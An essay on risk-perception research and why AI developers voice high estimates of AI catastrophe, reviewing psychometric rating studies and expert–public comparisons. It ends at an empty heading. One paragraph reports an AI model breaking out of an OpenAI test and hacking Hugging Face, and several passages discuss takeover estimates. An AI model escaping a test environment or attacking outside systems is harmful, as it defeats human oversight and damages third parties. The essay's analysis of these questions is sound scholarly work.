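# Familiarity with Present AI Systems and Fear of Future Ones: What Risk Perception Research Can Say About AI Builders

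## Why builders' fear of AI looks like a puzzle

Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is, which can differ a good deal from the measured harm. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and driving. Many readers conclude from this work that people fear a technology less as they grow used to it. Artificial intelligence fits that conclusion badly in one respect, because some of the highest publicly stated estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe come from people who develop it for a living.

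Evan Hubinger is a well-documented case. He leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger replied publicly that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Few people can know current models better, and in a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the ablest people, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

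Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an estimate too, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. People in the field often call such a number p(doom). A plainer term is catastrophe estimate, meaning a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Amodei's wording is looser than this definition, and Hubinger's is stricter. Axios also cautions that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, so readers should not treat it as a measured frequency.

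### The bias argument

The study of risk perception grew out of a dispute over nuclear power. In the 1960s engineers and officials held that it was safe, much of the public disagreed, and many specialists attributed the disagreement to a lack of information. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour, assuming that a society accepts whatever level of danger it lives with. The psychologists who began the psychometric paradigm in the 1970s asked people directly instead. Paul Slovic, a leading figure among them, explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the work had a practical aim, since well-meant policies may fail if health and safety regulators don't know how people think about hazards.

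In a typical study, participants rate a list of hazards on numerical scales, such as how new each hazard is, how much control exposed people have over it, whether it could kill many people at once, and how soon its effects appear. They also rate how risky each hazard seems overall, and this rating is its perceived risk, regardless of its measured harm. Researchers then look for scales that rise and fall together, which they can summarize with a single underlying score called a factor. One factor, dread risk, combines ratings including how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and dreaded a hazard is. Another, unknown risk, combines ratings including how new, unobservable and poorly known a hazard is and how delayed its effects are. Hazards that score high on dread risk generally also seem riskier to people.

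Advanced AI would rank high on both novelty and dread. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, treats AI as a typical example of a new hazard that people feel they have little control over, and contrasts it with traffic, which is familiar. A superintelligence that kills everyone would add death on the largest scale. A critic can therefore make a bias argument, which starts from the claim that people overrate hazards that are new and dreaded. On this view, people would give high estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe whether or not AI was really so dangerous, so those estimates deserve a discount.

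Agar and Vilaça (2025) come close to this in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They name simple unfamiliarity as one thing that distorts how people see a threat. They also call superintelligence a "charismatic" threat, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's word for the quality that makes a person seem set apart and endowed with exceptional powers. Worry can rise because of new evidence or for some other reason, such as a well-made film, and they conjecture that both happened after ChatGPT appeared. Their historical comparison is with Halley's Comet. In 1910 people feared what would happen when the Earth passed through its tail, but there was less talk of this when the comet returned in 1986.

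The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the psychometric studies. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, "inflamed by our ignorance of what future AIs might be like". His blog post *AI fear is mostly fear of future* cites a precedent from fifty years ago, when the public pictured a nuclear-powered future unusually vividly and in effect voted against it.

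Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show whether it is true. Agar and Vilaça acknowledge this, and they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Hanson spends most of his Quillette essay on economic reasons to expect gradual and mostly lawful change, with many competing suppliers who test their systems because they bear the losses from failures. Those reasons don't depend on risk perception research. Also, perceived risk is a rating on a scale, while a catastrophe estimate is a probability, so inferring a bias in the second from a bias in the first requires a further assumption.

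### Why builders seem to be a counterexample

If newness inflates fear, fear should shrink as the newness wears off, and the people who work with AI models every day should be the calmest. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check), describes the opposite at his company. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. This is one employee's impression of one company, and senior staff differ from junior staff in many ways besides their time with the models.

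Coxon's account may be more telling. He worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" while people at Anthropic understood them well. Staff at both companies work with frontier models every day, so if he is right about the difference in attitude, familiarity with the models is unlikely to explain it. Something else probably does, such as whom each company hires or what its staff read and discuss.

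One possible explanation is that the fear is insincere. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", with both companies approaching stock-market listings. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports another suspicion, that calls to slow down come from a wish to slow the enormous spending. But Albergotti (2025), who has covered technology companies for many years, writes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark are not faking it. Coxon, who no longer has a product to promote, said that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express their fear in private. These accounts don't prove what anyone feels, but they suggest that marketing is not the whole explanation.

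The future-systems reply rests on taking the estimates at face value. Builders are familiar with present systems, meaning AI models that exist and can be tested when the builders make their judgement. Their catastrophe estimates concern future systems, which do not exist at that time and which people usually describe as matching or exceeding humans at nearly all tasks. Nobody has used or worked on these future systems, so familiarity with present ones need not lower the estimates.

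Hubinger, an insider, makes this reply in a follow-up post. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. He could know the present fleet thoroughly and still say so without contradicting himself. But if future systems are unfamiliar to everyone, they are unfamiliar to builders too, and Hanson's remark that fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by ignorance may then apply to Hubinger as much as to a newspaper reader. So the reply might restore the bias argument by removing builders as a counterexample to it.

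### Three meanings of "familiar"

Much of the confusion comes from using "familiar" in several senses. A man who has driven the same car for twenty years is familiar with it from experience, but he may not be able to explain how the brakes work or know how often that model crashes.

Familiarity, in the plain sense, means having used a technology or worked on it, and AI builders have more of it than anyone. Understanding how the technology works is different, and with AI the gap between the two is unusually wide. Developers set up a training process that adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Clark, as Albergotti quotes him, compares the technology to something grown rather than made: "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand." A person can therefore work on a model for years without fully understanding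 how it works.

Familiarity with AI's risks is also different from familiarity with AI systems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) sorted people by their "prior familiarity" with AI existential risk, meaning how much they already knew of the argument that AI could end humanity. Someone can know that argument without ever having trained a model, and some people who do train models know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, distinguishes familiarity with machine learning from familiarity with safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources or their own survival. It concludes that skill in developing AI need not bring expertise in AI safety, just as a software developer need not know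 much about cybersecurity.

These need not push fear in the same direction. Years of uneventful use might calm a person, but an afternoon spent on a good argument that AI is dangerous might alarm them, and that would also count as greater familiarity in the Harvard study's sense. Understanding AI better could have either effect, depending on what the person learns. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) lists proximity to AI and knowledge of AI as separate influences on how people see it, along with media framing and whether they have general or specific uses in mind. The psychometric factor of unknown risk, by contrast, combines "new" and "poorly known". This causes few problems for most hazards, since new things tend to be poorly known. But a frontier model can be part of an engineer's everyday work and still be poorly known to science.

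### Builders, AI researchers and safety researchers

The people in these examples do different jobs, though headlines tend to lump them together as "the people building AI". Builders are those who develop frontier AI models, including the leaders of the companies. Coxon is the clearest example because he spent three years on pretraining, the large first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. However, his resignation post gave no probability of his own. Amodei counts as a builder because he leads one of these companies.

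AI researchers are a much larger group, and most of them have never trained a frontier model. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate of 10 to 20% Axios reports alongside Amodei's, helped found the field with his work on neural networks, but he now belongs to this group because he left Google in 2023. Safety researchers study how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some work at universities or non-profit institutes, and others, like Hubinger and Marks, work inside the companies, as closely with the models as any builder does.

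Some AI builders later become safety researchers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers and that made ChatGPT possible. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His estimate is not directly comparable with Hubinger's because it assumes a reckless course that he hopes the world will avoid.

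The distinction matters because someone who already thinks AI may be very dangerous has an obvious reason to become a safety researcher. We can therefore learn little from Hubinger's 10% alone about how daily contact with models affects a person's fears, since his fear may well have come first and led him to the work. For the same reason, fear is more puzzling in Amodei, or in a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, than in Hubinger, whose post drew the headlines. But their fear may also have come first, because a worried person might join a frontier company believing that the technology is coming anyway and that careful people should be the ones to develop it.

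### Where the present ends

The future-systems reply depends on a distinction between present and future systems, but a future system becomes a present one once it exists and someone can test it. That takes years for bridges or power stations, but it can take only a few months in AI.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, discusses a recent study of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence from the public version, and that its spending on computing power is growing even faster, which could explain the gains even if AI did little to speed up its own development. The second objection concerns only the cause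 of the acceleration.

Reassurance based on present AI systems may no longer hold once those systems change, as the economics writer Noah Smith's change of mind illustrates. Early in 2023 he argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could not yet threaten the human race. They could only talk, he reasoned, so they would have had to persuade people to destroy themselves or teach them how. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, from February 2026, he still thinks he was probably right about the models of that time, but he has become a lot more worried about AI that kills people.

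A system can also be present for some people and future for others at the same time. In July 2026 an AI model broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. CBS News notes that one of the two models under test had not yet been released to the public. That model was a present system for the staff who ran the test, but still a future one for nearly everyone else, who could know it only by description. Hubinger's "within the next decade" covers both models that his colleagues may be testing within months and a superintelligence that no one has come close to building.

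## What rating studies found about familiarity and perceived risk

The bias argument assumes that people judge a hazard to be more dangerous when it is new to them, and many people have learned this as a settled finding. For example, a 2004 Columbia University teaching slide, titled *Perception of risk* like Slovic's article, lists "Familiar" and "Not Dreaded" under "Less Risky", and "Unfamiliar" and "Dreaded" under "More Risky". The ratings support the link between dread and perceived risk much better than the link with unfamiliarity.

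### From ratings to a map of hazards

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the study that later rating studies followed. Their participants were 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, in Oregon. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. They kept the tasks and wording as close to the original as they could.

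Participants see a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, vaccinations, food colouring and mountain climbing. In the 2013 study, 42 people judged the benefits of each item and the other 33 judged the risks. Those judging risk thought about the chance of dying, put the items in order, and gave the safest a score of 10. An item that seemed twice as risky as the safest got 20, and there was no upper limit. An item's perceived risk is the geometric mean of its scores, a type of average that a few very large numbers cannot easily distort. In 2013 it ranged from 17, for food colouring and two other items, to 77, for handguns.

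Next, all the participants rate the same 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far a person's skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
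- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Averaging the ratings across participants produces a table with 30 rows and nine columns. None of the columns measures familiarity in the sense of having used a technology or worked on it. The closest is the newness scale, on which participants rated whether the risks are "new and novel ones, or old and familiar ones". This describes the hazard in general, so a pilot and someone who has never flown could give commercial aviation the same rating.

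Factor analysis then reduces the nine scales to two factors, which accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Researchers can plot each item by its scores on these factors, with dread risk on one axis and unknown risk on the other.

Slovic's 1987 article made such a map of lay people's judgements widely known. An earlier chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reported that different groups of people and different sets of hazards had produced much the same map. Splitting nuclear power into parts such as uranium mining and reactor accidents barely changed it. Dread risk, one of the map's two axes, was the most important factor in lay people's judgements, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk were much less closely related to a hazard's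 position on the map.

### The 1978 correlations

A correlation shows how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that only two of the nine scales in the 1978 study had a statistically significant correlation with perceived risk. Dread correlated at 0.64, and severity (how likely a mishap is to be fatal) at −0.67. The minus sign probably comes from the way the original study numbered its severity scale, because Fox-Glassman and Weber describe the result as agreeing in direction with their own, and their scale gives higher numbers to deadlier hazards.

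The correlation between newness and perceived risk was 0.05. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. Dread could therefore account for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk across these hazards, and newness for about a quarter of one per cent.

Ratings of how well the exposed people know the risk had a correlation of −0.20 with perceived risk. The scale runs from 1 (known precisely) to 7 (not known), so better-known hazards seemed slightly riskier, the opposite of what one would expect from the teaching slide. This could easily be due to chance, because with only 30 hazards a correlation has to reach about 0.36 in size to pass the usual test of significance.

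### The same hazards in 2013

The table gives Fox-Glassman and Weber's published averages for the six hazards people rated riskiest, then for the seven they rated newest. Nuclear power is in both groups and is listed only once, with the riskiest.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Newness (1 = new, 7 = old) | Known to the exposed (1 = precisely, 7 = not known) | Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
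| Handguns | 77 | 5.74 | 1.78 | 5.53 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 3.73 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.84 | 1.79 | 5.08 |
| Fire fighting | 56 | 5.97 | 1.79 | 5.15 |
| Police work | 54 | 5.89 | 2.32 | 4.74 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 5.70 | 2.14 | 4.68 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 4.07 | 4.41 | 4.19 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 3.28 |
| Prescription antibiotics | 20 | 4.38 | 4.23 | 3.33 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 4.07 | 5.04 | 2.60 |
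| Food preservatives | 17 | 4.34 | 4.73 | 3.04 |
| Contraceptives | 17 | 4.44 | 4.04 | 2.75 |

Of the hazards in the table, only nuclear power fits the idea that people fear what is new. Perceived risk averaged 35 across all 30, and six of the seven newest hazards scored below that. Five of the six rated riskiest were things people have lived with for generations and know to be deadly. The published averages give a correlation of a little under 0.3 between a hazard's age and its perceived risk, with older hazards seeming riskier, but this too is small enough to be due to chance.

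Fox-Glassman and Weber also fitted a multiple regression, which estimates how perceived risk changes with one scale while the other eight stay the same. In this analysis, newer hazards did seem riskier, with perceived risk 14.4 points higher for each additional point of newness. But perceived risk was also 17.3 points higher for each additional point in how well the exposed people knew the risks. Involuntary hazards and controllable ones also seemed riskier, while neither dread nor severity had a significant effect of its own.

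The first of these results gives the bias argument some support. But new hazards are usually also less well known, and the two scales had a correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. Two hazards that differ in newness but match on the other eight scales are therefore rare on this list, perhaps nonexistent. More typically, a hazard that is one point newer than another is also one point less well known. The newness adds 14.4 points and the lack of knowledge subtracts 17.3, so the newer hazard comes out about 3 points lower.

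In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013, it ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, but it still had the highest dread rating, and participants rated only handguns as riskier overall. The two groups of participants were very different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect dread to fade at the same pace as unfamiliarity.

### A worked example with AI

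A second regression used the two factors in place of the nine scales:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × unknown + 4.36 × dread

A score of zero on either factor is the average for the 30 hazards, and a hazard that is average on both gets a perceived risk score of 35.3. Both effects were statistically significant and together accounted for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk. The minus sign before "unknown" means that more unknown hazards seemed less risky.

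AI was not on the list, so the following scores are invented to show how the equation works. Suppose people see present AI as slightly more unknown and slightly more dreaded than the average hazard, and give it 1 on both factors. Its perceived risk is then 35.3 − 4.48 + 4.36, or 35.2. Suppose future AI gets 3 on unknown and 4 on dread, because nobody has experience of it and it might kill everyone. Its perceived risk is then 35.3 − 13.44 + 17.44, or 39.3. If future AI were as dreaded but no more unknown than present AI, its perceived risk would be 48.3.

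In this example, future AI seems riskier than present AI only because it is more dreaded. The extra dread adds about 13 points, and the extra unfamiliarity subtracts 9. A critic using these studies to discount fear of future AI would therefore have to base the argument mainly on dread.

I would not conclude that unfamiliarity calms people, however.

A more ordinary explanation for the minus sign is that the unknown factor in 2013 combined newness and lack of knowledge with delayed and non-fatal consequences. It did so because the poorly known items on the list were mostly things like food colouring and preservatives, which people may rate as fairly safe because they seldom kill anyone. A superintelligence would be new, poorly known and lethal. The only item near that combination is nuclear power, which was rated both the newest and the deadliest on the list, and even its newness score of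 3.73 is close to the middle of the scale. Applying the equation to AI that doesn't exist yet means extrapolating well beyond the hazards it was derived from.

The numbers are also uncertain because nine overlapping scales are hard to separate with 30 hazards, and only 33 people supplied the risk scores. Recruiting more people would have limited benefit, because averaging turns each hazard into a single data point. *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022) contains the reviews of a plan to replicate the 1978 study with 14 hazards and some additional items about the pandemic. One reviewer, Toby Wise, warned that with so few items the analysis could miss a real correlation however many people took part.

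### Longer and newer lists

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, dealt with that problem by collecting ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, which they call the Basel Risk Norms. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, from −100 to 100, and another 2,360 people rated them on the nine scales. Together, the nine scales still predicted about 82% of the variation in perceived risk for items that the researchers had held back from the model.

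But with a thousand risks instead of 30, unknown risk no longer stood out as a clear dimension of its own. The researchers used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, and found one dominant component, which included dread and fatality and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second component explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Some of the scales expected to define it, including newness and knowledge, were related at least as closely to the first.

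Hussain and colleagues also compared the ratings with existing data on the words themselves, such as how common a word is, how familiar people find it and how early in life they learn it. These measures had an average absolute correlation of 0.26 with perceived risk, and controlling for the nine scales reduced it by only 0.03. Although familiarity with a word is different from familiarity with a technology, the result suggests that the standard scales don't capture something about familiarity that affects how risky things seem.

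AI is among the 1,004 items, and the paper mentions it several times as an example but discusses no result specific to AI. The researchers finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT, so AI's position in the norms reflects how people saw it before most of them had talked to a chatbot.

Two other studies covered fewer hazards. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including contemporary concerns such as fake news on the internet, and found the same two factors in the averaged ratings. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used surveys of Americans about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of dread, catastrophe and fatality grouped together in all four cases, as did ratings of how little the public and scientists know. Newness did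 not consistently join either group, and control and voluntariness formed a third factor in two of the four cases. Dread is the more consistent of the two main factors in this research, and newness is only weakly linked to the other.

### Perceiving a risk and accepting it

Familiarity may affect how much risk people accept more than how much they perceive. Starr argued that the public tolerates roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards with the same benefits. Slovic and colleagues reported that when researchers asked people directly, voluntariness was only one influence on acceptance, and familiarity, control, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe seemed to be others. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* also lists "the knowledge or familiarity of the risk" among the considerations for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

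The 1978 study and its replication measured acceptance separately. Participants said whether each hazard was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safer than it needed to be, and those who found it too risky said how many times safer it should become. Dividing perceived risk by that number gives the acceptable level. Motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the people who had judged risks wanted them 7.9 times safer on average, so the acceptable level was about 6.3. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but their average was only 1.1, so people on the whole accepted the risk as it stood. Motor vehicles and handguns are both old and familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't determine how much risk people accept.

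Acceptance of risk rose between the two studies. In 1978, people found the risk acceptable in about 40% of their judgements and wanted more safety in 50%. By 2013, the figures were 66% and 26%. People also saw the hazards as older and better known than before, but the order of the hazards from safest to riskiest hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the studies. This is roughly what we would expect if familiarity made people more willing to live with a danger without changing their view of which dangers are greatest.

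Fox-Glassman and Weber think growing familiarity probably explains part of the change, but also point out that many of the hazards had become safer. Firearm deaths in the United States, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The original participants, whom Fischhoff and his colleagues described as generally liberal and environmentally minded, may also have had stricter standards from the start.

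The distinction suggests that familiarity could affect AI builders in a way the bias argument leaves out. Years of work on AI models might make someone more willing to carry on despite a 10% chance of catastrophe, without changing their estimate of that chance. Asking people for their estimates would not reveal this effect, because an estimate measures only how likely they think catastrophe is.

### Comparing hazards, comparing people and following one person

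The correlations from the 30-hazard studies all compare hazards with one another, but explaining why the people who know AI best aren't the calmest about it requires comparing people. A correlation across hazards doesn't imply the same correlation across people. Even if familiar hazards were rated less risky than unfamiliar ones, the people most familiar with a particular hazard could still rate it riskier than other people do.

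Average ratings can hide differences between people with more and less experience of a hazard. On average, people thought that smokers know the risks of smoking well, and gave smoking a perceived risk of 56. They thought that people exposed to food colouring know its risks poorly, and gave it 17. Neither study tested whether lifelong smokers rate smoking as less risky than non-smokers do, or whether workers in a food colouring factory rate colouring as less risky than shoppers do. If both were true, the better-known hazard would still have the higher average rating, even though the people with more experience of each hazard saw it as less risky.

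The 2013 study found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards. It could not have detected one within individuals, because different people rated the risks and the benefits. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had every participant rate both and analysed the individual answers. They found a very strong inverse relationship, in which high perceived benefits went with low perceived risks.

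Several researchers have examined how averaging ratings across participants affects the results. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, questioned the apparent assumption that qualities such as dread belong to the hazard itself, since they might vary with the rater. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999), in *Simultaneous Analysis of Individual and Aggregate Responses in Psychometric Data*, warned that comparing average scores can hide information, and used a statistical model that analyzes individual and average responses together. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, pointed out that averaging hides the variation among participants and makes the relationship between the scales and perceived risk look stronger than it is.

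Bronfman's group also noticed that studies which stopped averaging had usually also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. They separated the effects of these two changes in a survey in Santiago, Chile, and found that each reduced how much the scales explained about perceived risk by about the same amount. The 60% or 82% that the scales can explain across hazards is therefore a poor guide to how well they would explain why one engineer is more worried than another.

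*Participant-focused analysis* offers some evidence on the other side. It concludes that the classic model may also explain differences among people when combined with information about their social and demographic circumstances, although those circumstances explain little by themselves.

Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how much people agreed about the 30 hazards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone puts them in the same order. Agreement was 0.37 for perceived risk and only 0.26 for newness. People evidently disagree about what counts as new, even among hazards like bicycles and X-rays, so there is no reason to expect builders and the public to agree on how new AI is.

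Comparing people cannot show how experience changes anyone's perception of risk. If smokers worry less about smoking than non-smokers, smoking may have reduced their worry, or they may have started because they were never very worried. Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff at Anthropic are the most concerned has the same problem, since worried people might stay longer or rise further. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the same people repeatedly. Neither the 1978 study nor its replication did this, and the replication surveyed a different group of people 35 years later.

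If a study followed AI engineers for several years and found that their fear rose, it would also be hard to tell whether they had come to see the same danger differently or the danger had grown. Smoking is much the same hazard in the fifth year as in the first, but the AI models the engineers work on would have changed several times.

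## Whether people who work with a technology judge it safer

Researchers usually compare two groups at a single point in time, such as experts and the public, or heavy users of a technology and people who rarely use it, because following the same people takes years. The group with more contact is often somewhat less worried. There are exceptions, and in the best-known comparison the less worried group had no special contact with most of the hazards it judged.

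### Risk assessors and nuclear power

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published that comparison in *Rating the Risks* in 1979. They gave the list of 30 activities and technologies to 15 experts and three groups of lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club). The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. But the experts thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays were more risky than lay people did, and police work and mountain climbing much less risky.

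To find out what people meant by risk, the researchers compared their judgements with technical estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the items. The experts' average judgements followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay people's judgements followed the estimates only moderately. The experts' judgements were also unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, including newness and dread.

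The experts ranked nuclear power 20th even though they apparently agreed with the lay groups that it was new, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. When they rated the hazards on the nine characteristics, their averages were much like those of the lay groups, and nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on all nine. So it doesn't seem that they ranked it 20th because familiarity had made it feel less new or dreadful.

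The 15 were also professional risk assessors who did not build or run reactors, so they had no particular reason to be used to the technology. The comparison is therefore about knowing a hazard's risks, and it provides little evidence about people who work with one technology all day.

Much of the disagreement about nuclear power was about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had concluded that the worst credible accident would promptly kill 3,300 people, and that the odds against one in the next year were about 2,000,000 to 1. No reactor accident of that size had happened, so a count of past deaths could not show who was right.

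### What experience can miss

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argue in *Facts vs. Fears* that experts may be as prone to overconfidence as lay people when they have to go beyond the available statistics to judge how a technology might fail. Part of their evidence comes from people who worked with the technology in question.

The three researchers had shown college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. Some students saw the full diagram, and others saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Everyone estimated what share of failures each branch caused, including a last branch for all other problems. Judging by the answers of students who saw the full diagram, removing the three branches should have raised the share for "other" from about 8% to about 47%, but the share only doubled.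 Professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

In another example, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and their errors were independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Their errors may well have been related, since they were all judging the same embankment, but it is still a poor result for people working in their own field.

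The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, praised its advances but was certain that even this study had understated its uncertainty. The official odds of 2,000,000 to 1 were therefore a weak standard for judging the public's fear excessive.

Everyday experience can also reassure people because serious accidents are rare. Slovic and colleagues point out that poor drivers speed and tailgate trip after trip without an accident, and take this as proof of their skill. A fatal accident happened only about once in every 3.5 million trips, while a person makes perhaps 40,000 trips in 50 years of driving, so almost no one has one, whether they drive well or badly. This kind of experience could make people calmer without teaching them much about the danger.

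### Whether experts differ from the public at all

The 1979 result encouraged a general belief that experts judge risk differently from lay people, and more accurately. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies on the question and found little evidence for either claim. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences such as age, education and gender, which correlate with judgements of risk among both experts and lay people. For example, if most of the experts in a study are men and half of the public are women, gender may explain some of the gap.

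Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, reported that only one earlier study had checked the accuracy of both expert and lay judgements, and that it had used a mixed group of just 15 experts. They recruited a larger group of insurance underwriters, whose work involves judging risks, and compared them with university students. Both groups were quite good at ranking potentially lethal events by likelihood. Wright and colleagues then asked whether it makes sense to assume that expert risk assessors are better at judging the size of risks.

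According to the Swedish risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg, in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), experts generally perceive risks in the same way as the public and as strongly. But they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does.

*The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, from CARISMAND, a European research project on culture and disasters, describes a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard from nuclear technology as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. They presumably understood radiation equally well in both cases, so understanding alone is unlikely to explain the difference. CARISMAND also cites work by Sjöberg from 2002 and 2004 in which the same dimensions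 explained the risk perceptions of experts and the public. This conflicts with the 1979 finding that the nine characteristics made no difference to experts.

Sjöberg's exception makes the AI case more puzzling. Company leaders are responsible for managing the risks of the models they develop, so by his account they should be much less worried about those risks than the public is. Amodei's estimate of 25% doesn't seem to fit that account. He may not see the whole danger as his to manage, since his company doesn't control its competitors' models.

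It is also unclear why people responsible for a technology tend to rate its risks lower. They may know more about the safeguards, or they may want to defend their work. They may also have taken the job because they already thought the risk was small, in which case the responsibility did not cause their lower ratings.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which engineers materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, offers a better comparison with AI builders because the experts surveyed were scientists working in the field. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele et al., 2007) compared national US surveys of nanoscientists and the general public. The scientists were generally more optimistic than the public about the benefits, but more worried about some of the possible effects on the environment and long-term health.

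Nobody could yet have observed the long-term effects of such new materials, so the scientists were at least partly judging the future. They could be more worried about those effects without being hostile to the technology in general or lacking contact with it. A scientist who knows how small particles behave may think of a health problem that wouldn't occur to most people.

Polls had found that the few Americans who said they knew much about nanotechnology were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some people concluded that support would grow as more of the public heard about it, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, tested this by giving members of the public balanced information about the risks and benefits. They found no support for the hypothesis. People reacted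 differently to the same information depending on their cultural values.

This suggests that the people in the polls who already knew about nanotechnology were unusual to begin with. Enthusiasts for new technology are more likely to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it. The experiment undermines the inference from the polls, but it doesn't show how a career in nanotechnology affects someone's fears, because reading a short text is much weaker contact than years in a laboratory.

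### Academic AI experts and the next ten years

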